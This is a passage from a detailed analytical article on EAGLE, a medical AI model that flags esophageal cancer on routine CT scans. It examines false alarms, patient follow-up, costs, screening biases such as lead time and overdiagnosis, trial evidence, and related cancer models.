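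The estimate of false alarms may be too low. Endoscopists in the study found inflammation of the esophagus, which can thicken its wall, in 4,890 people, or 11% of those examined. If EAGLE flagged a tenth of them, that alone would produce about 1,100 false alarms per 100,000 scans.

Rates also vary widely from place to place. *Profiles and Findings of Population-Based Esophageal Cancer Screening With Endoscopy in China* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2023) combined 44 studies covering nearly a million endoscopies and counted severe dysplasia or worse as a positive finding. The table applies EAGLE's figures to these results, assuming 98.5% specificity and the same mix of cancers and precancerous lesions as in the five-province study.

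| People examined | Lesions per 100,000 | Found by EAGLE | False alarms | Flagged people who have a lesion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High-risk areas | 1,030 | 643 | 1,485 | 30% |
| Other rural areas | 480 | 300 | 1,493 | 17% |
| Cities | 120 | 75 | 1,498 | 5% |

In the high-risk areas, doctors offered an endoscopy to everyone of the right age. In the other rural areas and the cities, they offered one only to people selected by a risk assessment, so lesions are even rarer in the general population there.

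Age affects how often a warning is correct almost as much as place does. Endoscopists found a lesion in 0.52% of people in their forties and 2.73% of those in their sixties. By the same calculation, about 18% of warnings would be correct in the younger group and 54% in the older one. A hospital could avoid many false alarms by running EAGLE only on scans of older patients, but it would miss the occasional younger person with cancer.

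### The Suining simulation

In July 2023, EAGLE's team simulated a screening program in Suining, a city in Sichuan, in which only people with a positive CT scan went on to endoscopy. 申 reports that this raised the share of endoscopies that found a malignant lesion from 1.7% to 5.2%, or from one in 59 to one in 19.

Using CT results to choose who gets an endoscopy would be a large improvement for a place with too few endoscopists. A county able to perform 1,900 endoscopies would find about 32 lesions if it didn't use scans to select people, and 100 if it examined only those with a positive scan.

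The simulation's main weakness is that its three esophageal cancers were resampled from past cases rather than found among the people screened in Suining. The result therefore shows what could happen if such patients turned up, and the saving still has to be confirmed in a real program. The paper does not give the total number of lesions. If these three were the only ones, the percentages would fit a group of about 177 people, 58 of whom had a positive scan. Missing one cancer would then have cut the yield from 5.2% to about 3.5%.

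The 1.7% starting point is plausible for a high-risk area. China's national endoscopy program has a detection rate of 1.69% in such areas, according to *Preference for endoscopic screening of upper gastrointestinal cancer among Chinese rural residents*. But that figure includes stomach cancer. Li and colleagues' figure for the esophagus alone is 1.03%, which suggests that a real program might start from a lower yield.

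The two yields also indicate how many people EAGLE flagged. If F is the flagged share and S the sensitivity, the yield among flagged people is S × 1.7% / F. Setting this equal to 5.2% gives:

F = S × 1.7 / 5.2 ≈ 0.33 × S

At 90% sensitivity, EAGLE must have flagged about 29% of the people, which implies a specificity of only about 72%. At 98.5% specificity, the yield would have been 5.2% only if EAGLE had missed 19 of every 20 lesions. The team was running EAGLE in its high-sensitivity mode, which can produce this many false alarms.

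Sensitivity also determines how many people the county would have to scan to fill its 1,900 endoscopy places. If EAGLE found 90% of lesions, the county would need to scan about 6,500 people, and EAGLE would miss 11 lesions. If EAGLE found 62%, roughly what its separate figures for cancers and precancerous lesions imply, the county would need to scan about 9,300 people, and EAGLE would miss around 60 lesions. Most of these would be new scans done for the program, so they would expose people to extra radiation and someone would have to pay for them.

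### Ninety flagged patients

In the prospective hospital test, EAGLE flagged 90 patients. Of these, 48 were already in the usual care pathway, so their doctors probably learned little from the warnings. A team of specialists considered the other 42 and advised 16 of them to have an endoscopy. Three did, and one of the three had esophageal cancer.

That cancer might have gone undetected for months without EAGLE. It is also the only new cancer reported from the test, and one case is too few to estimate how many others the system would find. The yield of one cancer in three endoscopies is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 91%. The three patients may also have agreed to endoscopy because they already had trouble swallowing, which would make them more likely to have cancer than the 13 who did not have one.

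The low uptake is a clearer warning, even allowing for the small sample. Three of 16 is 19%, with an interval from about 4% to 46%, so it is likely that fewer than half of such patients would go. The effect on the number of diagnoses follows from multiplying the steps together:

cancers diagnosed = cancers present × sensitivity × share referred × share who attend × sensitivity of endoscopy

In the first example, doctors would diagnose about 14 of the 100 cancers if they referred 90% of the patients whose cancer EAGLE flagged, 19% of those referred attended endoscopy, and endoscopy detected 94% of the cancers in those who attended. Raising EAGLE's sensitivity from 90% to 95% would add fewer than one diagnosis, while raising attendance to 50% would add about 24.

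DAMO has spent four years improving its model's sensitivity and specificity. In a hospital like this one, having a nurse telephone everyone with a positive result might now help patients more than another year of training the model.

### Why people do not have the endoscopy

Fear of the tube and the price of sedation are obvious reasons to decline endoscopy, but uptake can stay low even when the procedure is free. The Henan program offered free endoscopies to 43,423 people at high risk of esophageal or stomach cancer, and only 18.4% accepted. The share was almost the same in EAGLE's hospital test, even though those patients had a suspicious area on a scan, while the people in Henan were offered endoscopy based on a questionnaire about their habits and medical history.

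Guo and colleagues found that people with a family history of esophageal or stomach cancer were more likely to attend than those without (21.4% versus 16.8%), as were people who had previously had a disease of the upper digestive tract (19.6% versus 13.4%). People with a university education also attended more often than those who had only been to primary school.

People aged 70 to 74, the oldest group, had the lowest uptake, at 11.2%. Yet among those who attended, this group had the highest odds of an abnormal growth in the esophagus, 3.7 times those of people aged 40 to 44. Older patients may reasonably feel too frail for an endoscopy, or may not want treatment for a cancer that causes no symptoms. But some probably stay away because they feel well and nobody has explained why a lung scan should lead to an endoscopy.

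Higher uptake is possible. Li and colleagues found that 50% of people invited in high-risk areas had an endoscopy, as did 52% in other rural areas, compared with 24% in cities. Screening programs have operated in the high-risk areas for decades, and many residents probably know someone who has died of the disease. Uptake varied widely between studies, so a rural hospital can't assume it will reach 50%.

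Opportunistic screening is also harder to follow up because the patient did not ask for it. Someone admitted with pneumonia may have gone home before a specialist reviews the warning, and may live hours from the nearest endoscopy unit. The doctor who ordered the scan may be a lung specialist with no routine for arranging an endoscopy. The EAGLE paper does not explain why the 13 patients in its test did not have one, and the team needs to know the reasons before it can design a better follow-up service.

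### Who reviews a warning

A radiologist would normally look at a flagged scan before anyone contacts the patient. At 98.5% specificity, 100,000 scans produce about 1,590 warnings, which would take a radiologist about 130 hours to check at five minutes each. At 99.2% specificity, checking would take about 75 hours, and at the check-up figures about 12.

In the Changchun study, radiologists who reviewed the scans discarded nearly half of the older model's false alarms. If a reviewer did the same for EAGLE but also wrongly dismissed five of the 90 cancers, about 10% of the remaining flagged people would have cancer, instead of 6%, and around 750 people would avoid an unnecessary endoscopy.

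Having a radiologist review the warnings works well when the cause is a benign tumor or a swollen vein that the radiologist can recognize. It is much less useful for the early cancers that EAGLE was built to find, because radiologists usually can't see them on a non-contrast scan. The review adds nothing if radiologists accept every warning, but they lose much of the system's advantage if they dismiss every warning for which they see no thickening.

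A reviewer can partly overcome this by using information that isn't in the image. Difficulty swallowing, weight loss, heavy drinking, a parent with esophageal cancer or a wall that has thickened since an older scan would all make a faint warning more credible, while a clear endoscopy from the previous month would make it less credible. The specialists in EAGLE's hospital test recommended endoscopy for only 16 of the 42 patients they considered, so they evidently did not accept the warnings automatically. The other 26 patients would need follow-up to show whether any of those decisions was wrong.

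In *继胰腺、胃、肠癌后，阿里达摩院发布食管癌筛查AI模型* (2026), the newspaper 新快报 quotes Zhou Jian, the radiologist at Sun Yat-sen University Cancer Center, as saying that the next priority is to connect EAGLE's warnings to radiologists' review, the written imaging report and referral for endoscopy. Zhou wants prospective studies to test whether this pathway finds early lesions more efficiently. Putting the warning in the written report is a modest but important step because it gives the patient's other doctors a record of the finding, even if the patient changes hospitals.

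### What a false alarm costs

DAMO algorithm specialist Guo Guangyu told 申 that a false alarm could make a patient spend more than 1,000 yuan on an examination. An endoscopy under sedation costs about that much. If everyone flagged in the 100,000 scans had the examination, the false alarms would cost the following amounts at 1,000 yuan each.

| Specificity | Cost of all false alarms | Cost per cancer found |
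|---:|---:|---:|
| 98.5% | 1,500,000 yuan | about 17,000 yuan |
| 99.2% | 800,000 yuan | about 9,000 yuan |
| 99.94% | 60,000 yuan | about 700 yuan |

These sums leave out travel, lost wages and the radiologists' time. Even so, 17,000 yuan per cancer is not excessive if earlier detection saves the patient from major surgery, though the sums don't show whether it does. Patients without cancer pay the 1,000 yuan and don't get that benefit.

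Endoscopists' time may be the more serious constraint. One endoscopist doing 16 to 24 examinations a day would need about three months to examine 1,500 false alarms. If hospitals ran EAGLE on 100 million non-contrast CT scans, roughly China's yearly total, a specificity of 98.5% would produce at most about 1.5 million false alarms, equal to 5% of the upper endoscopies the country now performs. The real number would be lower because many of the scans cover other parts of the body. A specificity of 99.94% would produce at most about 60,000 false alarms.

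Besides costing money, a false alarm can harm the patient. Han and Liu include anxiety, complications and the number of extra endoscopies among the outcomes that screening studies need to measure. Sedation for endoscopy carries a small risk, which is higher in an elderly patient who has just had pneumonia.

A clear endoscopy may not completely rule out cancer either. If endoscopy misses 6% of the 90 flagged cancers, about five people with cancer will be told they are healthy, along with roughly 1,500 who are. The risk of cancer in this group is about one in 280, higher than the one in 1,000 before the scan. EAGLE's outline could help the endoscopist choose which stretch of the esophagus to stain and examine closely. After a strong warning, a repeat scan or endoscopy some months later may also be sensible.

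### Half a million chest X-rays

*AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) describes a much larger opportunistic screening project with more organized follow-up. Between January 2025 and August 2026, AI software examined 494,688 routine chest X-rays at 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania. It examined the X-rays regardless of why they were taken, including those of patients who had come in after an injury.

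Radiologists reviewed the images, and an external panel re-reviewed those the software had flagged. They selected 4,288 examinations for follow-up, which uncovered 209 previously undiagnosed lung malignancies. Patients who had a follow-up CT scan got it within 29 days of the X-ray, and some then had a PET scan, a biopsy or an airway examination. The project reviewed outcomes every month, which gives staff a chance to notice patients who have dropped out.

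The 209 malignancies are 4.9% of the selected examinations, close to the 6% calculated for EAGLE at 98.5% specificity. But in the X-ray study, radiologists had already reviewed the software's warnings, so the share of cancers among the original warnings was presumably lower. The 4.9% also depends on how many of the selected patients completed their tests, which Cipriano does not report. If many did not, the selected group contained more than 209 cancers.

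Follow-up is easier after a suspicious chest X-ray than after a warning from EAGLE. After an X-ray, the next test is usually another scan, which takes minutes and involves no tube or sedation. EAGLE starts with a CT scan, so the next test is endoscopy, which people fear. A European hospital with good follow-up attendance after chest X-rays should not expect the same for endoscopy.

An advantage of using scans made for other reasons is that the project found cancers in people whom an ordinary screening program would not have invited. Of 189 patients with suitable data, 45.5% were younger than 55 or older than 75, outside the age limits for lung screening in the Czech Republic. Daniel Kvak, who presented the results, is chief technology officer of the Prague company Carebot and so has a commercial interest in such software.

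The study had no comparison group without AI. Radiologists looking at the same X-rays would have noticed some of the 209 malignancies unaided, so the software added fewer than that. The study also doesn't show how many cancers both the software and the radiologists missed. It does show that hospitals can process hundreds of thousands of images and follow up the suspicious ones, which EAGLE's test of 90 flagged patients can't yet show.

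### Choosing people with a blood test

Doctors could also use a blood test to decide who needs an endoscopy. Dying cells release DNA fragments into the blood. Fragments from a tumor often have a different pattern of methylation, the chemical tags that help switch genes on and off, and the test looks for these patterns. Doctors can use it for people who have never had a CT scan, but it requires a new blood sample and a laboratory.

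Han and Liu describe a test of three such markers that had a sensitivity of 85.5% and a specificity of 95.3% in a prospective study of 1,429 people at several hospitals. Sensitivity was 77% for stage I cancers and 56% for stage 0, in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the surface layer. The stage 0 figure is close to EAGLE's 52.5% for precancerous lesions, though the patients were different. Another test, which uses the genes OTOP2 and KCNA3, found 87.4% of cancers and precancerous lesions with a specificity of 93.3%.

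The larger difference is in false alarms. Among the 100,000 people in the first example, the three-marker test would find about 86 of the 100 cancers and raise 4,700 false alarms, so only 1.8% of those with a positive result would have cancer. The test may also find fewer cancers in people without symptoms, because the study used samples taken at diagnosis.

Some tests that look for many cancers at once have a higher specificity, around 99.3% to 99.5%. But a positive result from these tests can point to cancer in almost any organ. Han and Liu note that false alarms in one large study led to long investigations and extra procedures. A false alarm from EAGLE is simpler to resolve because the doctor knows to check the esophagus.

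The two methods could also be used in sequence. If the 1,590 people flagged by EAGLE had the three-marker blood test before an endoscopy, and the two tests made their errors independently, the blood test would be positive in 77 of the 90 people with cancer and in about 70 of the 1,500 without. Doctors would then perform about 147 endoscopies instead of 1,590, and more than half would find a cancer. Patients who hesitate to have an endoscopy after the CT result alone might well agree to one after a second positive test.

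Adding the blood test meant missing 13 cancers that EAGLE had found. In practice, most of the missed cancers would probably be early tumors, because they are hard to see on a scan and also release little DNA. It would therefore be unwise to rule out cancer based on a negative blood test when the CT warning is strong.

### Choosing people from their health records

K-ECAN, the Kettles Esophageal and Cardia Adenocarcinoma Prediction tool, estimates a person's risk from information already in electronic health records, such as age, weight, previous diagnoses and routine laboratory results, so it needs no scan or new blood sample. Its developers used the records of more than 10 million American veterans, according to the University of Michigan's *AI can predict certain forms of esophageal and stomach cancer*.

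K-ECAN predicts adenocarcinoma of the esophagus and the top of the stomach at least three years before diagnosis. It could alert a doctor at a convenient time, such as when a patient is due for bowel-cancer screening or needs a new prescription for an acid-reducing drug. About half of the people who develop these cancers have never had reflux symptoms, so doctors who look only for heartburn will miss many of them.

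*Screening for Barrett's esophagus and esophageal adenocarcinoma* reports an AUC of 0.77 for K-ECAN. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of people without cancer would catch about 41% of those who later develop it. At EAGLE's false-alarm rate of 1.5%, K-ECAN would catch only about 13%.

This comparison somewhat understates the value of K-ECAN, which predicts future cancer, whereas EAGLE detects existing cancer. A three-year warning gives doctors time to find and monitor Barrett esophagus before it becomes malignant. K-ECAN also covers the type of esophageal cancer on which EAGLE has probably been tested least.

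A record-based score could be more useful for deciding which scans need closer attention. A hospital might use a lower EAGLE threshold for patients whose records suggest a high risk and a higher one for everyone else. A hospital in China would need a different score, since K-ECAN does not cover squamous cell carcinoma. Even in the United States, researchers have yet to validate K-ECAN outside the veteran population, and hospitals still have to build it into their record systems, as *A Practical Guide to Incorporating Novel Barrett's Screening/Surveillance Tools into Clinical Practice* points out.

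## Finding a tumor months before diagnosis

Gefen reports that EAGLE sometimes detected esophageal cancer months before doctors diagnosed it. Figures were not available for how many patients this involved or how many months earlier the system found their tumors. Lead time is the interval between detection by a test and the date the patient would otherwise have been diagnosed. A long lead time helps a patient only if treatment works better at the start than at the end.

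### Searching old scans

To measure early detection, researchers start with patients who have a confirmed cancer and search hospital archives for non-contrast chest scans taken before the diagnosis. They run the finished system on those scans at a fixed threshold and count how many it flags. They should also check that the system marked the place where the tumor was later found, because at a specificity of 98.5%, EAGLE would flag one or two of every 100 old scans even if none of them showed a tumor.

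According to EHangzhou (2025), the city of Hangzhou's English-language website, DAMO's team tested its stomach-cancer model on CT images taken before 11 patients were diagnosed and found that it could detect the cancer 2 to 10 months earlier. One patient, a 45-year-old with locally advanced stomach cancer, had a non-contrast scan for another disease six months earlier, while having no digestive symptoms.

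Calculating a detection rate from the 11 patients requires knowing how many patients' older scans the team searched, which EHangzhou does not report. If only 11 patients had an older scan and the model flagged all of them, its true detection rate on such scans is probably above 70%. If the team searched the scans of 100 patients and the model flagged 11, the rate is 11%. A report on EAGLE's early detections would need to include the number searched.

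The "2 to 10 months" also depends on when the patients happened to have a scan. Someone scanned six months before diagnosis can show a lead time of six months at most, even if the tumor had been visible for a year. The actual gain would be somewhat shorter than the time between scan and diagnosis, because a flagged patient still has to wait for a review and an endoscopy.

Patients with an older scan may also differ from other patients. A tumor that narrows the esophagus can cause pneumonia by making food or saliva run into the airways, so the cancer may be the reason a patient had a scan for pneumonia shortly before diagnosis. The tumor on such a scan would be fairly large, and detecting it would be weak evidence that the AI can find cancer in people who feel well.

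This explanation is less likely for the pneumonia patient Wang Qifeng described to 申, because a scan taken two years before the diagnosis showed a thickened wall, and the patient had not mentioned any trouble eating at the time.

But Wang went back to that scan knowing what to look for and where, which makes a faint change much easier to see. In a fair test, a reader would review such scans mixed with those of people who stayed healthy, without knowing which are which. EAGLE's software doesn't have the benefit of hindsight, provided that the old scans weren't used to train it.

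### How much survival differs by stage

Doctors can use an endoscope to remove a lesion that is still confined to the mucosa, and more than 95% of these patients are alive five years later. Wang puts five-year survival at about 10 to 15% once the cancer has spread, whatever the treatment. Patients can usually swallow only liquids about half a year after the first symptom.

Wang saw this decline in his grandmother. He was in his second year of medical school when doctors in Changzhi, Shanxi, found a tumor about 5 centimeters long in her esophagus. The first stage of treatment let her eat again, but her esophagus later developed a leak, and she died eight months after the diagnosis.

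The argument for EAGLE is that it could allow some patients to have their cancer removed at the mucosal stage instead of treated after it has spread. Going by the survival figures, about 95 out of 100 such patients would be alive after five years, instead of 10 to 15. But these figures come from different people, diagnosed at different points in the disease. Survival is counted from diagnosis, so part of the gap would exist even if treatment did nothing.

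### Eight months earlier, the same date of death

Suppose a man notices trouble swallowing, is diagnosed on 1 September 2027 and dies on 1 July 2028, ten months after diagnosis. Now suppose EAGLE had flagged a scan and an endoscopist had confirmed the cancer on 1 January 2027, but the tumor had already spread and treatment did not slow it. He still dies on 1 July 2028.

| | Diagnosis | Death | Survival after diagnosis |
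|---|---|---|---:|
| Diagnosis after symptoms | 1 September 2027 | 1 July 2028 | 10 months |
| Diagnosis after a flagged scan | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2028 | 18 months |

His recorded survival has risen by 80%, but he has not lived any longer. He only learned of the cancer eight months earlier, and may have spent those months in treatment. This effect, called lead-time bias, also raises five-year survival rates. A patient who would have died four and a half years after diagnosis counts as a five-year survivor if the cancer is found eight months earlier, even if he dies on the same day.

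A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 12% of patients with spread disease survive for five years and that they die at a constant rate, r:

e^(−5r) = 0.12, so r ≈ 0.42 per year

If the diagnosis comes eight months earlier but every patient dies on the same date as before, the five-year mark falls 4.33 years after the original diagnosis. Survival at that mark is e^(−4.33 × 0.42), or about 16%. Eight months of lead time thus adds four of the 83 percentage points between 12% and 95%. Lead time would have to be almost five years to close that gap by itself.

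For a cancer that kills this quickly, a few months of lead time therefore explain little of the difference in survival between stages. They could still create the appearance of a modest benefit. If five-year survival is four percentage points higher among patients whom EAGLE flags than among other patients, the difference may exist only because their survival is counted from an earlier date, not because they live longer.

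### Slow tumors and harmless lesions

A scan taken at an arbitrary moment is more likely to catch a slow tumor than a fast one, because the slow tumor is visible for longer before it causes symptoms. Suppose ten slow and ten fast tumors become visible each year, and the slow ones take two years to cause symptoms while the fast ones take six months. On any given day, 20 slow tumors and five fast ones are visible but have not yet caused symptoms, so 80% of the tumors on the scans are slow, although the two kinds arise equally often.

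Slow tumors usually have a better outlook. If five-year survival is 40% for people with slow tumors and 10% for those with fast ones, regardless of when doctors find them, it will be 25% among patients diagnosed after symptoms and 34% among those found on a scan. The nine-point difference arises entirely because scans find a larger share of slow tumors. This effect, called length bias, is larger in this example than the effect of eight months' lead time.

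Wang's patient may be an example of this. The esophageal wall was already thick two years before the diagnosis, so the tumor had probably grown slowly. A patient with a fast-growing tumor would have had a normal scan two years earlier, and Wang would have had no missed chance of detection to describe.

Overdiagnosis is the extreme case, in which doctors find a lesion that would never have caused symptoms in the person's lifetime. The lesion may stop growing, or the person may die of something else first. For invasive esophageal cancer, the second route is probably the more important. If p is a person's yearly risk of dying from other causes and L the lead time in years, the chance of dying of something else before the cancer would have surfaced is:

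1 − (1 − p)^L

| Yearly risk of dying from other causes | Lead time 8 months | Lead time 2 years | Lead time 5 years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 5% | 3% | 10% | 23% |
| 20% | 14% | 36% | 67% |

Overdiagnosis is a minor concern when an invasive cancer is found months early in a reasonably healthy person, but a serious one for a frail patient scanned because of heart failure or severe lung disease. Opportunistic screening covers many such patients, and a doctor could reasonably decide not to investigate a warning in someone unlikely to live long enough to benefit.

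Overdiagnosis is a much larger concern for precancerous lesions. In the high-risk provinces, EAGLE would find about 376 of them per 100,000 people. At the rate in the cohort that Han and Liu cite (15.5% over a median of 8.5 years), about 58 of these lesions would become cancer in that time and about 318 would not.

Pathologists cannot yet reliably tell which 58 these are, so doctors would offer to remove most of the lesions. Removing a lesion through an endoscope is far less drastic than surgically removing the esophagus, but it can cause bleeding, a tear or a scar that narrows the passage. Many people in high-risk areas would accept those risks. Including these lesions in a five-year survival figure for "cancers found by AI" would greatly inflate it, because most people who have them would be alive after five years without treatment.

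### Were the early tumors still curable?

The press reports do not give the stage of the tumors that EAGLE flagged on older scans. In many cases nobody can know it, because the patient had no endoscopy or operation at the time to provide tissue for a pathology report. Researchers can only estimate from the old images how deep the tumor had grown.

Growth rates give some idea of what a few months might change. If a tumor grows equally in all directions and its volume doubles every T months, its diameter t months earlier was:

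earlier diameter = later diameter × 2^(−t / 3T)

A tumor 5 centimeters across at diagnosis would have measured 2.0 centimeters eight months earlier if its volume doubled every two months, 3.1 centimeters if it doubled every four months, and 4.0 centimeters if it doubled every eight. These growth rates are hypothetical, but the tumor would not have been tiny at any of them. Two years before diagnosis, the tumor that doubled every four months would have been only about 1.3 centimeters across, so finding a tumor on a scan long before diagnosis is much more valuable than finding it shortly before.

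Treatment depends not only on a tumor's size but also on how deeply it has grown and whether it has reached the lymph nodes. The 95% survival applies to lesions in the mucosa, which are the hardest for EAGLE to detect, and it misses nearly half of the precancerous ones. If the wall is thick enough for a person to notice on an old scan, the tumor is probably deeper, since even T1 tumors that went to surgery averaged only 4.9 millimeters, just under the usual limit. Wang's patient may therefore have needed major surgery even two years earlier, though quite possibly with a better chance of a cure.

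A range of benefits is more realistic. A few patients would avoid surgery because EAGLE flagged a shallow tumor. More would have an operation, perhaps with drugs or radiation, while the cancer was still confined to the esophagus and nearby nodes. Others would learn earlier that their cancer had already spread. DAMO's stomach-cancer model offers some encouragement, since about 40% of the cancers it detected in trials at two hospitals were in people without symptoms, according to EHangzhou. But the 45-year-old in its example also had no digestive symptoms, and had locally advanced cancer half a year later.

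### Do people live longer after endoscopic screening?

Endoscopic screening in China provides the best evidence on whether finding esophageal cancer early prevents deaths. In Yangzhong, a high-risk county, doctors screened 12,453 people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2012 and found 106 esophageal cancers, 104 of them at an early stage. *Massive Endoscopic Screening for Esophageal and Gastric Cancers in a High-Risk Area* reports that 89% of the patients with esophageal or stomach cancer survived for five years, a much higher rate than is usual for patients diagnosed because of symptoms.

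All three biases could affect that comparison. Endoscopy finds much smaller lesions than CT does, so the lead time may be several years. Suppose 30% of patients diagnosed in the usual way survive for five years, again with a constant death rate. A lead time of two years would raise this to about 49% without postponing any deaths. The remaining gap, from 49% to 89%, is large enough that treatment probably helped, but we can't tell from survival figures how much.

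Counting deaths in the whole population avoids the problem. If screening only makes the diagnosis earlier, just as many people die of the disease each year as before. Han and Liu describe a cohort study of 637,500 people that made this comparison for cancers of the esophagus and stomach together.

| Compared with controls | Change in new cases | Change in deaths |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who had the endoscopy | −23% | −57% |
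| Everyone invited, including those who did not attend | −14% | −31% |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because people who accept an invitation tend to smoke less and look after their health, and would have died less often anyway. The two rows are consistent if about 54% of the people invited attended, since 54% of 57 is about 31. New cases also fell, which suggests that removing precancerous lesions prevented some cancers. If screening had mainly found harmless invasive tumors, the number of cases should have risen. But the groups were not randomized, and the areas may have differed in diet, smoking or medical care.

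Two randomized trials address that weakness. *Effect of an Endoscopy Screening on Upper Gastrointestinal Cancer Mortality* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported on a trial that assigned whole communities to screening or no screening. Han and Liu report that in high-risk areas, deaths from esophageal and stomach cancer over 7.5 years were 22% lower with screening (95% confidence interval 9% to 34%).

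This is the strongest evidence that early detection saves lives, but it does not show the effect on esophageal cancer separately. If each of the two cancers caused half of the deaths, the overall 22% reduction could come from a 22% reduction in both, or from 34% in one and 10% in the other.

*Initial results from a multi-center population-based cluster randomized trial* probably describes the start of the same trial, with 345 clusters and 149,956 eligible people. In high-risk areas, where everyone was offered an endoscopy, 92.9% of the esophageal cases found were at stage 0 or I. Elsewhere, a questionnaire first identified people at high risk, and only 53.3% of the cases found were early. This second figure is imprecise because only 0.1% of those examined had a lesion.

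The other trial, ESECC, looked at esophageal cancer alone. It randomly assigned 668 villages in Hua County, Henan, to a single endoscopy with iodine staining or to no screening. The ASCO Post's *Endoscopic Screening and Esophageal Cancer Incidence and Mortality* reports that screening had a "numeric benefit" in both new cases and deaths after nine years. That phrase usually means there were fewer cases and deaths with screening, but chance could explain the difference.

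ESECC may have been too small to show a benefit. Its registration, *Efficacy of Endoscopy Screening on Esophageal Cancer in China (ESECC)* (2012), lists a planned enrollment of about 16,000 people in each group. If 80 in 100,000 people died of esophageal cancer each year without screening, the unscreened group would have about 115 deaths over nine years. If screening truly reduced deaths by 22%, the screened group would have about 90. A trial of that size would reach statistical significance only about four times in ten. Its result is therefore compatible with that of Xia and colleagues, and neither trial rules out a fairly small benefit from screening for esophageal cancer.

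All of this evidence comes from China, where nearly all cases are squamous. For adenocarcinoma, Han and Liu write that regular endoscopy of people with Barrett esophagus has no established effect on deaths. They cite a meta-analysis in which patients whose cancer was found during this monitoring died less often than other patients, but lead-time and length bias could also explain the difference.

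### From endoscopy to CT

In the endoscopy trials, treating esophageal and stomach cancers earlier prevented some deaths, so EAGLE could plausibly save lives too. The trials can't show how many deaths a program that starts with CT would prevent. Endoscopists in the trials could see flat patches in the lining and remove them before they became cancer. EAGLE would miss many of these patches, so its benefit would have to come mainly from finding invasive tumors.

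An example shows how the losses add up. Assume that half of the people invited to endoscopic screening attend and that endoscopy detects 94% of their lesions. The program then finds 47% of all lesions. In a CT program, assume that 80% of people have a scan, EAGLE flags 60% of the early lesions, half of the flagged people have an endoscopy, and endoscopy again detects 94%:

0.80 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.94 ≈ 23%

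The CT program finds half as many early lesions, so if the reduction in deaths were proportional, it would be about 11% instead of 22%. In EAGLE's hospital test, doctors advised 16 patients to have an endoscopy, and only three (19%) did. If doctors referred everyone EAGLE flagged and attendance was equally low, the reduction in deaths would be about 4%.

This comparison is unfair to CT in assuming that a county has enough endoscopists to offer everyone an endoscopy. Where the alternative is no screening, an 11% reduction would be well worth having. The most similar existing programs use a risk score instead of a scan. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of Risk-Adapted Upper Gastrointestinal Cancer Screening in China*, tested this kind of two-step screening in people recruited in four Chinese cities from 2013 to 2019. Results for risk scores do not transfer directly to EAGLE,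 because a risk score identifies people who may develop cancer, while EAGLE looks for a lesion that is already there.

### The trial that would settle it

The decisive trial would randomly assign hospitals or counties to two groups. In one, EAGLE would read every suitable chest scan, a radiologist would review the warnings, and staff would help flagged patients get an endoscopy. The other would continue with ordinary care. After about ten years, researchers would compare deaths from esophageal cancer among everyone who had a scan, including flagged patients who never had an endoscopy.

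Such a trial would have to be large. For a conventional 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the total number of deaths needed in two equal groups is roughly:

deaths = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln RR)²

RR is the death rate with screening divided by the rate without it. The table assumes ten years of follow-up and 80 deaths per 100,000 people a year in a high-risk county, compared with China's average of about 12.

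| Reduction in deaths | Deaths needed | People per group, high-risk county | People per group, average risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 22% | about 510 | 36,000 | 230,000 |
| 11% | about 2,300 | 153,000 | 1,000,000 |

Randomly assigning whole hospitals would raise these numbers further, because patients at the same hospital resemble each other. Enrolling a million people per group seems more realistic for software that reads scans hospitals already have than for most medical trials, particularly if cancer registries supply the outcomes.

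Storing the control group's scans would make the trial more efficient. When the trial ended, researchers could run EAGLE on them and compare the people it flagged in each group. This comparison would exclude deaths from tumors that arose after the scan, which no reading of the scan could have prevented. If 100 of 100,000 people had a cancer at the time of the scan and 14 more developed one each year, 140 of the 240 cancers after ten years would have arisen after the scan. Researchers would need to use the same version of EAGLE for both groups. Because they would not run it on the control group's scans until the end, they would not withhold a known warning from anyone in that group during the trial.

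Researchers could get an earlier answer by counting advanced cancers, one of the outcomes in ESECC's registration. They should measure advanced cases per 100,000 people, which would fall if screening had a real benefit, rather than the share of cases that are advanced. Suppose a region has 100 cancers a year, 70 of them advanced, and screening adds 40 harmless early lesions to the count. The advanced share drops from 70% to 50%, but 70 people still have advanced cancer.

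A smaller trial could first test whether the pathway finds more early disease. Han and Liu describe a precedent, BEST3, a randomized trial of 13,514 primary care patients. Doctors offered one group a swallowed sponge that collects cells from the esophagus, which raised detection of Barrett esophagus about tenfold. Han and Liu stress that no one has yet shown the sponge reduces deaths from adenocarcinoma.

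The ESECC trial is registered to test endoscopy for everyone, without using a scan to choose who needs it. The EAGLE paper names no registered trial but lists what larger prospective studies still have to measure: how many flagged patients complete an endoscopy, how many additional early cancers they have, what the false alarms cost, and whether fewer patients need surgery to remove the esophagus, chemotherapy and radiation, or treatment for late-stage disease.

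## Looking for several diseases in one scan

EAGLE is DAMO's fourth cancer model for non-contrast CT, after models for the pancreas, the stomach and the bowel. A hospital could run all four on the scans it already takes, or use one general model that recognizes many conditions. The single-disease models are closer to use in screening because developers can tune each one to raise very few false alarms. General models cover far more diseases, but DAMO's general model needs scans taken with an injected dye.

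DAMO's interest in combining models was partly commercial. Pancreatic cancer and aortic tears are so rare that few people would seek a test for either one, as LatePost (2026) explains in *阿里达摩院医疗 AI，十年拼出一张图*. But a checkup client might pay for one scan that covers a dozen serious diseases. The team made "one scan, many checks" its central strategy and chose non-contrast CT because hospitals and checkup centers already use it widely.

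### PANDA and the pancreas

About 13 in 100,000 adults have pancreatic cancer, so a model that screens for it needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. At a specificity of 99%, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 people for every 13 who have the cancer.

PANDA locates the organ and then looks for a lesion, as EAGLE does. If the second network finds an abnormality, a third classifies it as pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the main form of pancreatic cancer, or as one of seven other kinds of lesion, such as a cyst or chronic inflammation. The third network does this by comparing the scan with typical textures, positions and pancreas shapes that it learned and stored during training.

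Cao and colleagues tested PANDA on several groups. The figures below are for detecting any lesion, not only cancer.

| Group tested | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abdominal scans from nine outside centers | 5,337 | 93.3% | 98.8% |
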